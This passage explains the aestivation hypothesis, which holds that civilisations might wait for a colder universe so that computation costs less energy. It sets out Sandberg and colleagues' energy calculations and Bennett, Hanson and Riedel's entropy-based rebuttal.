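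Sandberg and colleagues also show why a civilisation could hardly reach the full multiplier. Computing produces heat, so a machine has to use very little power to stay close to the final temperature. They consider a civilisation that fills a supercluster of galaxies, turns all its ordinary matter into energy and radiates the heat from a sphere 100 megaparsecs across. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the total energy, about 1.8 × 10⁶² joules.

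| Operating temperature | Power | Time until the energy runs out | Bits erased in total | Gain over using it all at 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 3 × 10⁹⁰ | 400,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 2 × 10⁹³ | 300 million |
| about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ years | 2 × 10¹¹⁵ | 3 × 10³⁰ |

(They print 10⁸⁰ erasures for the first case, but their power, time and temperature give about 10⁹⁰.)

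They consider the middle row more realistic than the last, in which the machine would have to wait about 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from each erased bit. Some theories predict that protons decay after 10³³ or 10³⁴ years. If they are right, ordinary matter would not last long enough for either case, and the gain would be closer to 400,000 than to 10³⁰. That is still a strong reason to wait if the rest of the argument holds.

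A message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation of this size, but 10³⁴ years would allow more than 10²⁵ crossings. For tasks that need a single global answer, the civilisation could think one step at a time and still complete an enormous number of steps.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object to this argument's assumption that energy is the resource that runs out. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of a computer's memory. That entropy can go into anything that is less disordered than its energy allows, not only into the sky. Each erased bit uses up one bit of this spare capacity for entropy, whatever the temperature of space.

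Suppose, for example, that one litre of water is at 360 kelvin and another is at 300. An ideal engine can run on the heat flowing between them, use the work to erase bits and put the resulting entropy into the cooler litre, until both reach 330 kelvin. The water's entropy can rise by about 35 joules per kelvin, enough to erase 3.6 × 10²⁴ bits. All the energy is still in the water, so the civilisation loses nothing by doing this today. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, as between hot stars and the cold space around them.

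Waiting for the sky to cool helps only once the water has reached a single temperature and only the sky is colder. If the engine used the sky at 3 kelvin straight away, it could get about 9 × 10²⁸ further erasures from the two litres. Waiting until the sky was at 10⁻⁸ kelvin would raise that to about 3 × 10³⁷, assuming for simplicity that water's heat capacity stays constant. Using the heat in small steps as the sky cools would gain almost nothing over using it all at once, because each step uses only a tiny temperature difference.

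Even at that stage, a civilisation could postpone the wait by building an insulated box, trapping some of the background radiation inside and using it as another place to put entropy. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to be dormant until it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. Until then, it has good reason to expand and to stop stars from wasting their potential. Astronomers might be able to see this activity.

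Their rebuttal removes the main reason for aliens to be dormant now, but a machine that must release heat into space would still benefit from waiting for a colder sky. A Matrioshka brain releases all its heat this way, so running now gives up that benefit. It would use up little of the energy in its star's mass, however, because a star like the Sun turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime. Bennett and colleagues also caution that they treat the sky as an unlimited cold reservoir. If the background radiation within reach can absorb only a finite amount of entropy, both the original argument and their reply may fail.
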